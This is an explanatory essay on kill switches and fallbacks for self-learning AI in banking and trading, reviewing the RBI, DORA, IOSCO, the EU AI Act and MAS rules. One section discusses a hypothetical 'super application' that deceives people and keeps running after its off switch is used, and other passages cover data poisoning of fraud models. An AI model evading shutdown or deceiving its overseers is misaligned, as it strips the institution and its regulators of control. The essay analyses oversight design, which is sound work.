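# Off switches for self-learning AI in finance: when a system can be shut down without interrupting the service

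## Switching off a model, an application or a service

A financial institution may one day need to shut down an artificial intelligence (AI) system at once. Whether it can do so without interrupting the service may depend on what the system does. If a bank switches off its fraud-detection AI, it can perhaps keep handling payments with simpler checks. Stopping a securities trading program suddenly may disrupt the service, because it can leave orders in the market with nobody managing them.

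An off switch, or kill switch, is a prepared way to stop a model or program immediately from outside it. In 2020, legal scholars proposed that every AI system in finance should have one and that the institution should be able to keep operating without the system. A critic replied that this may be impossible in securities trading, where stopping a program can lose orders. In June 2026, the Reserve Bank of India published a draft that would require banks to be able to override, suspend or deactivate any AI model instantly, according to Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’*. In October 2026, US supervisors were asking banks how they would stop AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human involvement, but had not made a shutdown mechanism compulsory, according to Dünya's *Bankalarda yapay zekâya sıkı denetim*.

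The verbs "override" and "deactivate" in the Indian draft describe different acts. A clerk who overrides a model replaces one of its outputs and leaves it running, while a bank that deactivates the model needs another way to do the model's work. How much else stops depends on which part of the system the bank switches off.

### The parts of a card payment

Suppose a customer taps a card in a shop. The terminal sends a request to the customer's bank, which has a few seconds at most to approve or refuse it. A model at the bank takes facts about the payment, such as the amount, the kind of shop and the time since the card's last use, and produces a score, say 0.87, for how much the payment resembles fraud. An application acts on the score. It might refuse payments that score above 0.95, hold those between 0.80 and 0.95 until the customer confirms them by phone, and approve the rest. It also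 applies rules that involve no machine learning, such as refusing any card reported stolen. The service is what the customer receives, in this case the ability to pay. For a retail bank this is a critical service, meaning one whose interruption would seriously harm customers, the institution or the market.

Supervisors use similar terms. The Bundesbank, in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in the Financial Sector* (2020), defined a machine-learning application as an algorithm together with its use case. The distinction matters because the danger often lies in what the application is allowed to do. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners in November 2026 that a simple rule-based agent that can start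 transactions may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

A model can also sit outside the payment path. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a global standard setter, described an example in its June 2026 consultation report. A large bank runs an agent that looks for new fraud patterns around the clock and drafts rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. If the bank switched it off, the approved rules would presumably keep working, but the bank would get no new ones from the agent.

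### What "self-learning" covers

Every machine-learning model learns from data before deployment. A self-learning system also keeps updating on new data after deployment, continuously or at intervals, so its behaviour changes over time.

With continuous updating, the system adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside the model that training sets) while it works, for instance each time an investigator confirms or dismisses a suspected fraud. The Bundesbank noted that models may reset their parameters "autonomously during live operation". With scheduled retraining, the model in use stays the same while a separate process trains a new version on recent data, every night or every week, then tests it and puts it into use. The Bundesbank's warning that retraining "can change everything overnight" applies here too, and it expected banks to justify how often they retrain. A fixed model changes only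 when staff train, validate and release a new one, and until then it gives the same score for the same input. The boundary between scheduled retraining and a fixed model is not sharp, since scheduled retraining with a person approving each version comes close to a fixed model that people replace often.

Banks usually appear to use fixed models. The European Central Bank (ECB) and national supervisors held workshops with 13 banks between May and August 2025. Ten of the banks used AI for credit scoring and ten used it for fraud detection. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the 13 allowed self-learning after deployment, so that models stayed stable and auditable. Some banks feed their experts' judgements back into the models during testing (ECB, *AI workshops with banks 2025*, 2025). This evidence is thin because the banks described their own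 practices and the sample is small, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

Singapore offers a partial counterexample. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) reviewed selected banks in mid-2024 and reported in *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) that some had set up automatic updating for uses such as fraud detection. Scammers keep changing their methods to avoid detection, so a fraud model becomes outdated faster than a model that summarises customers' phone calls. Some banks call these systems "dynamic AI" and restrict what may change without a person. For example, a system may retrain the same model on newer data but not alter its architecture (the model's basic structure) or its hyperparameters (settings that people choose before training, such as the number of decision trees). The banks also have to justify automatic updating, and they apply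 stricter data checks and more sensitive alarm thresholds to these systems. MAS has since issued guidelines on AI risk, which cover monitoring and change management and take effect from October 2027, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

These findings may conflict less than they seem to. A bank that retrains a model overnight and installs the new version after a test could fairly tell a supervisor that the deployed model does not learn. The Singapore banks may also do more retraining, though MAS did not specify how many banks it meant by "some banks". Supervisors do not object to updating as such. Prenio and Yong (2021), in *Humans keeping AI in check*, listed updating and retraining among what authorities already expected of traditional models.

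The evidence on trading is much less clear. The ECB's workshops concentrated on credit scoring and fraud. The FSB saw little evidence that firms use generative AI for fully autonomous trading, but this doesn't show how many firms let older kinds of machine-learning model update themselves. In banks, at least, an off switch will probably stop a model that was not learning at the time.

### Five kinds of stop

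An institution can intervene at five points, listed here from the narrowest reach to the widest, with the card payment as the example.

| Stop | What ends | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the learning | Updates to the model | The model scores payments with its latest parameters |
| Return to an earlier version (rollback) | Use of the current version | An older version scores payments in the same application |
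| Remove the model from the decision | The model's effect on payments | The application handles payments with rules, people or another model |
| Halt the application | The whole program, including its fixed rules | Payments, if the bank can route requests around the program |
| Halt the service | Card payments at this bank | The bank's other services, such as cash over the counter |

Freezing a model stops its updates, so it has no effect on a fixed model. A self-learning model that is frozen keeps everything it has learned so far, including its mistakes. Freezing therefore prevents further harmful updates but doesn't reverse those already made.

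A rollback can repair that damage if the bank has kept a sound older version. Restoring that version exactly requires its data, settings and trained parameters as well as its code, and banks in the MAS review had version control that covered all of these. Models from outside vendors are harder to roll back. Most of the banks had arranged for vendors to notify them of updates, but MAS noted that a vendor may not mention a change it considers immaterial. The bank may then not know which version it was running when the trouble began.

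Once the bank removes the model from the decision, it needs a fallback to take over, which may be an earlier model, fixed rules, people or a reduced service. It is unclear how many banks have one ready. MAS found that banks generally had contingency plans for AI, particularly in high-risk or critical functions, and that these plans named alternative systems or manual processes and included regular tests. The plans were not always specific to AI, however, and MAS wrote only that "a few banks may also have kill switches" for mission-critical AI, giving trading as an example. For fraud detection, the ECB heard that few banks had explicit fallback procedures for AI failures and that most relied on their ordinary controls for model risk. A general continuity plan may cover the loss of a fraud model, but it probably wasn't written for a model that still responds to every request but gives wrong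 results.

One emerging practice that the ECB lists avoids part of the problem because the fallback is already in use before anyone needs it. A bank runs its own model alongside external models from separate providers, both to share the load and to keep work going if one fails.

Halting the application stops more than the AI. In the card example, it also stops the rule that refuses stolen cards, although nothing was wrong with that rule. In trading, the application also keeps track of the firm's open orders, which are instructions to buy or sell that the market has accepted but not yet fully executed or cancelled. If the application stops while orders are open, they may remain in the market without the software that would have changed or withdrawn them. A firm could avoid this by removing only the model and letting the rest of the application manage the open orders, provided that its engineers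 built the application to run without the model.

Halting the service is the widest stop an institution can impose by itself. According to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, the Bank has been considering a wider one that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

Switching off a model, an application or a service does not reverse what it has already done. If an application has wrongly released a payment from a fraud hold, switching it off does not bring the money back. This is one reason the US examiners' framework treats an action's reversibility as a risk factor, separate from the size of the harm.

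### When the check is missing

Payments keep arriving while the bank moves from the model to its fallback. If a check is unavailable during that time, the application can let transactions through (fail open) or block them (fail closed). Failing open keeps the service running but admits any fraud the check would have caught. Failing closed prevents that fraud, but if the bank blocks every card payment, customers will see no difference from a halt of the service. A bank can also combine the two, for instance by letting small purchases through and blocking large transfers.

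The choice matters less when a payment can go ahead without the model. Fraud models at the banks in the ECB's workshops ran in real time and produced alerts for investigators to follow up. If the payment goes ahead before anyone reviews the alert, losing the model does not affect the payment, but investigators stop receiving leads. The system then fails open, even if nobody chose that. All the banks kept people involved, but in some cases only for oversight afterwards, such as when a client complained. If a model blocks payments without human review, the bank needs another way to screen them within seconds of losing the model.

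An orderly shutdown settles or hands over unfinished work in steps before the application ends. A trading program might stop sending new orders, then cancel the open ones, then report the firm's holdings to a human trader, and only then close. For card payments the process is short, because the application only has to answer the requests already in progress and pass new ones to the fallback. But an orderly shutdown takes time and relies on the application to carry it out. If the fault is in the part that cancels orders, using that part may make matters worse, and the firm needs another way to reach the market.

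### Two kinds of loss

Stopping a system can cost money in two ways. The changeover loss comes from stopping the system and moving to the fallback, such as payments that fail halfway, orders that go astray, or a holding that the firm can no longer offset with a planned second trade. The continuing loss builds up for as long as the system stays off. It includes the extra fraud that simpler rules miss, the honest customers those rules block, the wages of people doing the work by hand, and the trades the firm does not make.

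The changeover loss and the continuing loss help determine how long a fault must last before switching off is cheaper than leaving the system on. Let *C* be the changeover loss, *r* the continuing loss per hour after switching off, *f* the loss per hour if the faulty system is left on, and *T* the number of hours the fault would otherwise last. Switching off costs *C* + *rT*, and leaving the system on costs *fT*. When *f* is greater than *r*, switching off is cheaper once *T* exceeds *C* / (*f* − *r*). With invented figures of $100,000 for the changeover, $10,000 an hour for the fallback and $60,000 an hour for the fault, the break-even point is two hours. If the changeover cost nothing, switching off would be cheaper from the first minute, but if the fallback lost as much per hour as the fault, switching off would never be cheaper.

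Real losses will not run at constant rates. Fraud rules become less effective as criminals adapt, so *r* may start low and climb, and the cost of an abandoned trading position depends on later price movements. The person deciding may not know *f* at all. The two terms still call for different remedies, because a better fallback mainly lowers *r*, while an orderly shutdown lowers only *C*. A bank with tested backup rules for card fraud may face a small changeover loss and a continuing loss that it can tolerate for days. A trading firm may be able to stay out of the market for a week with some missed profit, yet lose a great deal in the minute it takes to leave.

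## The case for requiring an off switch and a working fallback everywhere

The off switch began as a small part of a larger argument about who should answer for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Finance*, Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues (2020) wanted financial firms to put named managers in charge of systems that nobody fully understands. They proposed the switch late in the paper, for a case in which the people in charge might lose control.

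### Why the duty falls on managers

Officials mostly supervise financial firms from outside, by reading reports, inspecting controls and penalising breaches. Zetzsche and colleagues gave three reasons why AI makes this harder. The people who build or use a system know more about it than the officials who inspect it. The system's behaviour depends on its data, so it may change from one day to the next. And AI systems interact with one another, sometimes with unexpected results.

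Self-learning makes the inspector's job harder still. If a bank retrains its lending model every week on new applications, then by June an inspector's findings from March will describe a version the bank no longer uses. Hiring more inspectors would help only a little. In *Regulating AI in Finance*, a summary for an Oxford law blog, Zetzsche, Arner and colleagues called it "nigh impossible" to regulate AI's impact purely by traditional means, even for authorities with unlimited resources and expertise.

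As an alternative, Zetzsche and colleagues proposed explicitly adding AI to the rules on managers' responsibilities that several countries adopted after the 2008 financial crisis. Under a UK regime that began in March 2016, each senior manager at a bank has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to keep the business under control. Australia introduced a similar regime for large banks in July 2018. Hong Kong's securities firms must name a manager in charge of each core function, including information technology. Under the proposal, the responsible manager would have to investigate an AI system, including any gaps in its data, before the firm used it. While the system was in use, the manager would have to be able to explain its function, limits and risks in enough detail for someone to rebuild the code.

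The threat of a penalty gives the manager a reason to investigate things that an outside inspector might never think to ask about. But a manager who doesn't write code may understand the system no better than the inspector does. The paper raises this objection and replies that managers can, from inside the firm, set risk limits, control spending on code and data, and design pay so that staff do not profit from recklessness. Personal responsibility would also extend to key developers.

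This reply is persuasive for a system that stays roughly as its developers designed it, but weaker for a self-learning one, because the manager's explanation goes out of date just as the inspector's findings do.

### From responsibility to the switch

Zetzsche and colleagues accepted that manager responsibility may fail if developers lose control of a self-learning system. In their example, the system uses data nobody expected it to use and produces unexpected correlations. A lending model might, for instance, reach customers' location records through a shared database and start refusing people who often visit a hospital. The manager may see only that refusals have risen, and finding out why could take weeks.

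The proposal is appealing because the manager can still switch the model off, and stopping a system takes much less knowledge than explaining or repairing it. Someone has to notice that the results are unacceptable, which is not always easy, but they don't need to know the cause.

Two requirements follow. Developers should program all AI used in finance so that the firm can switch it off. And, "most importantly", the paper adds, "the organization needs to be able to function with the AI turned off". Each firm would need a contingency plan with two parts:

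- the option to switch off the AI
- the measures the firm will take to deal with the consequences, such as manual trading in place of algorithmic trading, or manual allocation of the loan portfolio

An off switch is of little use without a fallback. In the earlier calculation, a firm with no fallback loses the full value of the service for every hour that the AI is off, so switching it off makes sense only if the fault costs more per hour than the whole service is worth. Many faults won't be that bad, and the manager will then have no good reason to use the switch. With a working fallback, it can be reasonable to stop a system before anyone has proved that it is faulty, though managers may still be unwilling to stop a profitable one.

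The paper applies the duty to all AI in finance, citing systemic risk and the sector's impact on people's lives. It does not argue for this wide scope at length, but its other points support it. If AI systems interact in unexpected ways, a firm may be unable to tell in advance which of them could cause serious harm. The paper mentions the Australian bank Westpac, which faced allegations of some 23 million breaches of money-laundering rules. Commentators traced these to a fairly minor piece of software. A rule limited to systems the bank considered important might well not have covered it.

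The cost of a universal duty also varies with how much a firm depends on its AI. If a bank uses AI only to help draft internal memos, staff can write them unaided as the fallback, and compliance costs almost nothing. The duty becomes expensive when a firm relies on a system that people cannot easily replace. Supporters can count this as a merit, since the firm must either pay for a backup or depend on the system less. But for a firm whose business no human could do by hand, the duty may amount to a ban.

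The paper does not define "function", so it is unclear whether the requirement amounts to a ban. In one of its examples, staff allocate a loan portfolio by hand, which may take days, and the main drawback is delay. In the other, a human trader can buy and sell but cannot revise thousands of prices a second, so the firm would do less business, more slowly. Most firms can probably comply if a reduced business counts as functioning, but many trading firms cannot if they have to offer the same service as before.

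The examples also cover only who does the work after the shutdown. A trader can't safely take over until someone knows which orders the program left open. The second part of the plan is broad enough to include these orders, because they are a consequence of switching off, but the paper gives no procedure for dealing with them. It therefore covers the continuing loss more fully than the changeover loss.

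### An application that ignores the switch

Zetzsche and colleagues conceded that manager responsibility could fail in a second way. Developers might build a "super application" clever enough to deceive people entirely and keep running after someone has used its off switch. The contingency plan would then be little help, because the firm's staff would be trading by hand while the program was still trading.

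They proposed deterring such behaviour with sanctions so severe that developers would have every incentive to make it impossible. They accepted that someone might still build a super application, perhaps at a cloud provider outside financial regulation. In that case, they expected personal responsibility to influence whether managers at regulated firms would adopt it.

The argument is weakest where it relies on severe sanctions. Sanctions can deter deliberate choices, such as leaving out the switch to save time or skipping a test of it. They do much less to prevent defects that developers don't know they have created, and an application that deceives people entirely is likely to have such a defect. The passage cites no evidence that severe sanctions would work.

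There is also a limit to how far larger penalties can help. Suppose a developer sees a 1 in 10,000 chance that an application will defeat its switch, and that the penalty would cost the developer $5 million. The expected penalty is $500, which might not pay for a day of extra testing. A penalty of $50 million would raise it to $5,000 on paper. But hardly any developer could pay $50 million, so much of the added threat would be empty. (These figures are invented, and a prison sentence or a ban from the industry would work somewhat differently.)

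Severe sanctions also conflict with a concern raised on the same page of the paper, that too heavy a burden on managers may lead careful people to avoid these jobs and leave them to the "reckless and unreflective". The paper therefore recommends proportionate responses that consider who actually failed, for example by skipping the investigation of the AI or bypassing the duty to explain it. It is easier to make penalties both severe and proportionate if the heaviest ones are for failing to take steps within a person's control. For example, a developer can make sure to test the switch but cannot guarantee that no future version will evade it.

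An engineering solution would probably work better than punishment. The paper places the switch "in the code", but a program that contains its own off switch might be able to ignore it. A switch outside the program would avoid this problem. The firm could cancel the credentials the program uses to send orders, or block its connection to the market. The program might keep running, but its orders would not be carried out. This works only if the program cannot restore its own access or find another route to the market.

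However, an outside switch prevents an orderly shutdown because it cuts the connection. It is the most reliable way to stop a misbehaving program, but also the most likely to leave open orders behind, unless the firm has separate software that can cancel them.

### What EU law already requires

European Union law already imposes something like the second requirement, though for information technology in general. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, trading venues and many other financial firms. It requires them to plan how to keep their "critical or important functions" running, meaning those whose disruption would materially impair the firm's financial performance, services or legal compliance. Card payments at a retail bank would almost certainly qualify.

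DORA requires firms to have continuity, response and recovery plans. As a rule, firms must test these plans at least once a year, and again after substantive changes to the systems that support critical or important functions. The tests must include switching from the main systems to the backups. Firms must also keep backups, set targets for how quickly each function should recover, and prepare to leave an outside technology provider without disrupting their business. The firm's management body is ultimately responsible for technology risk. This is similar to the 2020 proposal, except that the proposal called for a named manager rather than the body as a whole.

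DORA requires a kind of off switch for networks. Firms must design their network connections so that these can be cut instantly to stop trouble from spreading. There is no equivalent duty for models.

DORA has no separate rules for AI. If an AI system supports a critical function, the firm must plan for its loss as it would for any other technology, but the firm does not have to be able to work without AI. A bank could prepare for the loss of its fraud model by keeping a second copy in another data centre. That protects the bank against a fire or a power cut, but not against the model learning something wrong, because the copy will have learned the same thing.

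DORA is also unclear on whether weekly retraining of a self-learning system counts as a substantive change. If it does, the bank would have to test its continuity plans every week. It is also unclear whether a model's gradual drift into bad decisions counts as an incident when every computer is working normally. DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of the firm's systems, and gradual drift may not meet that definition.

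A European firm can therefore have a well-tested continuity plan but no fallback for a faulty model. There is some evidence that this happens. Several months after DORA began to apply, the ECB heard that few banks had explicit fallbacks for failures of their fraud models.

### The Indian guidance

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) made both demands in the June 2026 draft of its *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026). The draft covered every kind of bank that RBI regulates, from foreign banks to rural co-operatives, as well as non-bank lenders of all sizes, five national development institutions, credit bureaus, and companies that take over bad loans. It applied to all of these institutions' models, whether built in-house or bought.

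Stockbrokers and exchanges were not on the list because a different regulator oversees India's securities markets. The draft would have covered a bank's own trading desk, but not the specialist trading firms that may find the duty hardest to meet.

RBI's wording on switching off is milder than the news coverage suggested. In a paragraph on human oversight, RBI wrote that institutions should have safeguards including "override, suspension, or deactivation mechanisms, including kill-switch arrangements", but it did not specify how quickly these should work. Business Today described a power to use these mechanisms instantly. The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body, also wrote of "immediate deactivation" in its *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026).

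It also joins the three mechanisms with "or", so a bank that could only overrule individual outputs might claim to comply on a literal reading. The mention of kill switches suggests that RBI intended a stronger requirement.

The fallback requirement appears in a separate chapter and applies to all models, with or without AI. Continuity plans should cover "model unavailability, performance degradation, or failure", and RBI listed manual work, substitution and backup arrangements as fallbacks. "Degradation" includes model drift, which DORA does not clearly cover. A model's risk tier would partly determine how much planning it needs. The tier reflects the model's importance and complexity and, for AI, its degree of autonomy.

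Several other paragraphs would help a bank keep a fallback ready:

- Institutions should be able to recover from failed changes or unexpected results, which in practice will often mean a rollback.
- Contracts with model vendors should include continuity and exit arrangements.
- Models that update automatically need a defined limit on what may change, much as MAS had found at some banks in Singapore.
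- Customers dealing with an AI system should be able to switch to a person on request, so a bank with a chatbot has to keep some staff doing the same work.

The draft also allowed for old models as backups. Institutions would have kept a retired model in their inventory for at least ten years, counted from when it stopped serving as a backup.

Even so, RBI asked for less than the 2020 proposal did. Under RBI's draft, an institution's plan should include fallback mechanisms, but the institution was not explicitly required to be able to function on them. The draft also did not connect the fallback to the kill switch. The continuity duty presumably applies when staff deactivate a model, since the model is then unavailable, but the draft had no rule on how soon the fallback must take over, how often the institution should test it, or what should happen to unfinished work.

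RBI (2026) invited comments on the draft until 24 July. DSCI listed "kill-switch and deactivation practicalities" among the points its members might want to respond to.

RBI's final guidance, issued on 3 December 2026, keeps the kill switch, but Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that RBI declined suggestions to set uniform standards for kill switches. RBI also set no deadline for compliance. Each institution's board approves its own policy, in proportion to the size of the business and the risk of its models. *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards* (Kumari, 2026) reports extra safeguards for AI that can use tools or act by itself, including human oversight and checks on outputs.

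Neither press account mentions the fallback duty, so it is unclear whether the draft's wording on degraded models survived. The final definition of a model does make a simple fallback easier to keep, because it leaves out deterministic rule-based systems that use no statistical or similar techniques. The draft counted decision rules as models if they had a material effect on decisions, so a bank that kept fixed fraud rules in reserve would have had to get them independently validated, just like the AI they were meant to replace. Mint reports that banks must still manage the risks of the excluded rules appropriately where those rules are material to the business.

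## The case for a narrower duty, and the doubts about kill switches

The 2020 proposal would apply the same duty to a program that drafts memos as to one that trades shares. Some critics would vary the duty according to what each system does. Others doubt that a kill switch offers much protection, because it can cause damage or fail to stop the system.

### Lost orders

In *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, a chapter of the *Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Matthias Paul found the demand for an off switch reasonable at first sight. He imagined a fraud-detection system that keeps learning from a large set of transactions. If fraudsters feed it false data so that it lets their payments through (data poisoning), the institution has to switch it off. A credit card company should be able to do this without affecting its basic payment service. But Paul warned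 that in securities trading, orders or transactions "might get lost" when a firm switches off an application.

He made the point about trading in one sentence and did not give an example or explain how the orders would go missing. An exchange keeps its own record of the orders it accepts, so a firm is more likely to lose control of an order than to lose the order itself. Losing control is still a serious problem if prices are moving.

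Paul also restated the proposal in a stronger form. Zetzsche and colleagues wanted the organisation to be able to function with the AI turned off, whereas Paul's version requires the services to keep functioning. He then asked whether a firm could manage this without further damage. Suppose a trading firm stops its program, cancels its orders, takes a loss and carries on by hand with a few large trades. That firm would fail Paul's test but arguably pass the original one. Stray orders also fall within the contingency plan proposed in the 2020 paper, so the objection doesn't refute the proposal.

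The comparison between payments and trading is also uneven, partly because the card company removes only a fraud model and keeps its payment application running, while the trading firm halts its whole application. A card company that halted its payment application would lose payments too, and a trading firm might be able to remove only the model. But the services also differ in that a card payment is over in seconds, while a trading strategy can be half finished for hours, and someone has to decide what to do with the part already carried out.

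Paul's objection does show that the changeover needs its own design, which the 2020 paper did not provide. A better rule would cover the handover of open orders, including who cancels them and with what software. It would add to the 2020 duty without exempting trading firms.

EU law already works roughly this way for trading. Since January 2018, it has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, as an emergency measure. In a British legal commentary, EMLaw (2020) described the ability to kill an algorithm, or a group of them, from a central point as an existing requirement. Regulators had therefore made kill switches compulsory in the business where Paul expected them to be hardest to use. The EU rule addresses his worry directly because it concerns orders more than software, but a firm that cancels every order still owns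 what it has already bought.

### Regulating the use

More broadly, Paul objected to one set of rules for all AI. He compared AI to electricity, which has so many uses that nobody would try to oversee them all under one regime. He preferred common standards for functions that many industries share, such as identifying people, and specific rules for dangerous uses, such as certain kinds of high-frequency trading.

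He also argued that AI brings few new risks to finance. Lenders discriminated and traders cheated their clients long before they had AI, though he accepted that fast algorithms had made some of this worse. If he is right, requiring an off switch only for AI is odd, since a trading program with fixed rules can also send thousands of bad orders. But the same argument would support requiring a switch for all fast software.

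Self-learning systems are harder to fit into Paul's approach. He accepted that developers can lose track of what such a system is doing and thought this was "not so rare", though his evidence was a documentary about social media. He also thought the 2020 paper's standard of explanation was too strict. If managers had to explain every system well enough for someone to rebuild its code, firms might have to shut down many financial applications, including some without AI. He would settle for a general understanding of a system's functions, limits and risks, but conceded that this lower standard leaves it unclear how well firms could contain those risks. His concession strengthens the case for an off switch, because a firm depends more on being able to stop a system when its managers understand it less.

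Buckley, Zetzsche and colleagues soon qualified their 2020 proposal. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2021), they still described the off switch as mandatory, but "depending on the risk and impact assessment" and on a suitable contingency or continuity plan. They added that the extent would depend on the application. It is unclear whether the assessment determines if a system needs a switch at all, or only how elaborate the switch and the plan should be, in which case the duty is still universal.

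Their example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages in 2016. Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Tay shows how quickly malicious input can spoil a learning system, but it is a poor guide to switching off AI in finance. Nobody relied on Tay for anything important, so Microsoft needed no fallback and had no unfinished work to settle.

Buckley and colleagues also argued against an automatic kill switch. The law would give an algorithm limited legal personality and require it to hold capital to pay claims against it. If fines or damages used up the capital, the algorithm would stop. They objected that nobody can calculate the right amount of capital for a self-learning system whose limits are vague, and that supervisors have cheaper options, such as requiring firms to report AI losses and then restricting the systems responsible. A fine for last year's conduct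 could also stop a system that is now working properly, perhaps in the middle of a trade.

Basing the duty on a risk assessment saves money on harmless systems, but someone has to make the assessment before anything has gone wrong. The Westpac software, for instance, might well have received a low rating. The firm making the assessment also pays for the switch and the fallback, so it has a reason to rate its systems as low-risk. And an assessment can become outdated even if the model never changes. A bank might give a fraud model a low rating when the model only sends alerts to investigators, and later allow it to block payments. The bank would need to repeat the assessment after significant retraining and whenever it gave the model more power.

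### Two words in the IOSCO guidance

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body for securities regulators, has moved in the same direction. Its guidance isn't binding, but IOSCO's 130 members cover 99% of the world's capital markets, according to its director of standards development on the podcast IA (2026).

In June 2020, IOSCO consulted on draft guidance for asset managers and for market intermediaries, such as brokers. The second of its six proposed measures covered testing and monitoring. An explanatory note to that measure advised firms to build an adequate kill switch into their controls, give the right people access to it, test it before the system goes live and have suitable backup solutions. IOSCO's reason was that a system's behaviour may change in unforeseen ways as it processes more data, which applies particularly to self-learning systems.

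The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large financial firms, objected that October (GFMA, 2020). It accepted that kill switches may suit algorithmic trading but thought they might not always suit other uses. It asked IOSCO to refer instead to "appropriate controls", such as guardrails, caps and floors. It also argued that real-time monitoring, which the draft expected for all deployed AI, might be unnecessary or impractical.

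IOSCO published the final guidance in 2021. Firms should now ensure, "where appropriate", that they have an adequate kill switch. They should also monitor their systems continuously, but the guidance does not require them to do so in real time. GFMA may have influenced both changes, though other firms and associations also responded to the consultation. IOSCO did not adopt GFMA's wording on controls, and it kept the sentence on backup solutions and testing.

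Under the new wording, firms and their regulators decide which systems need a switch. In a passage on proportionality, IOSCO tells them to consider the activity, its complexity, the risks and the possible effect on clients and markets. The final version added the AI's degree of autonomy to this list. Small firms aren't automatically exempt, because their activities can still disrupt a market. On these criteria, a self-learning program that trades without human approval would almost certainly need a switch, while a model that sorts marketing leads probably would not.

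Sorting systems by use will lead firms to argue over the categories. GFMA wanted AI for market making (continuously offering to buy and sell) to face lighter requirements than other trading algorithms. Yet a market maker may have many open orders at any moment, so a sudden stop could leave more of them unmanaged than at a firm that trades occasionally.

IOSCO returned to the subject after large language models spread through the industry, publishing *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025), which drew on surveys of regulators and firms and on four roundtables in Europe, North America and Asia. The report concluded that the benefits and risks of AI depend heavily on its type and purpose, which supports the use-based view. IOSCO also promised to consider new tools for regulators.

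IOSCO published these tools in May 2026 as a supervisory toolkit. It covers every kind of AI, including agents, and the whole life of a system, but it is "non-binding" and "non-prescriptive", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026). IOSCO's announcement, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026), lists tools for governance, outside suppliers, disclosure and record-keeping, along with an extract for inspectors to use on site, but does not mention kill switches. National rules still apply because IOSCO designed the toolkit to complement them, as A&O Shearman's *IOSCO publishes final report on AI supervisory toolkit* (2026) notes.

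One part of the toolkit could help to decide where a switch matters. According to ipushpull's *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, a software vendor's blog post, the toolkit distinguishes four levels of human oversight:

- A person decides everything.
- The AI acts, but a person approves each step.
- The AI runs the work while a person monitors it and can step in.
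- The AI acts with no human review in real time.

If a person approves each step, they can stop the system from affecting the market by withholding approval. An off switch then adds less, though the firm still needs a fallback to get the work done. If a person only monitors the AI, they may need the switch to intervene, and monitoring is worth little without one. A vendor of software for controlling AI agents claims that no large institution lets such agents take live trading risk without human review. The claim does not cover older trading algorithms.

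### The "stop" button in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is stricter than IOSCO's guidance but covers fewer financial systems. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

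The term "safe state" covers the changeover, but the Act does not define it for finance. For a lending model, it might mean that unanswered applications wait in a queue for a person. For a trading program, it would presumably mean that no order remains in the market without someone managing it, so just cutting the power would not be enough.

Article 14 does not require the service to continue after the stop, and Article 15 mentions backup plans only as one possible way of making a system robust. But the Act does require an institution to suspend its use of a high-risk system if it has reason to believe that the system presents a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank without a fallback would then have to stop any lending that depends on the system.

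Neither of Paul's examples is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Annex III includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, except AI used to detect financial fraud. It also includes AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not mention securities trading. Paul was working from the 2021 draft, in which credit scoring was the only specifically financial use he found on the high-risk list. The final text added the insurance entry and the fraud exception.

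Lawmakers chose these uses mainly for the harm they could do to people's health, safety and rights. A biased credit model can keep a family from buying a home, so credit scoring belongs on such a list. But credit scoring is also fairly easy to stop, because most applicants can wait a day for an answer, while a shopper at a till or a trader with open orders cannot. The Act therefore requires a stop button for a use that is comparatively easy to stop, and leaves payments and trading to other laws.

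Paul praised the draft for regulating AI by its uses. But its criteria measure how much harm a system can do while it runs, not the harm done by stopping it, which was his worry about trading. A duty based on use would need to consider both harms.

The "stop" provision does not yet apply to credit scoring. An amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026.

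### Singapore's sliding scale

In draft AI risk guidelines published in November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed that financial institutions rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it, rather than follow a fixed list. Uses with higher ratings would get stronger controls. The duty would cover institutions of every kind, but a small firm with a simple chatbot would have much less to do than a bank that lets AI approve loans.

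Reliance is a useful addition because it comes closest to measuring the harm of shutting a model down. A bank that relies heavily on a model has more to lose when the model is off, and so has more reason to prepare a fallback. A list like the one in Annex III cannot capture this, because two banks may use the same kind of model for the same purpose while only one could manage without it. Under Buckley and colleagues' version, however, institutions would rate their own reliance, and a bank may not discover how much it relies on a model until it has to work without it.

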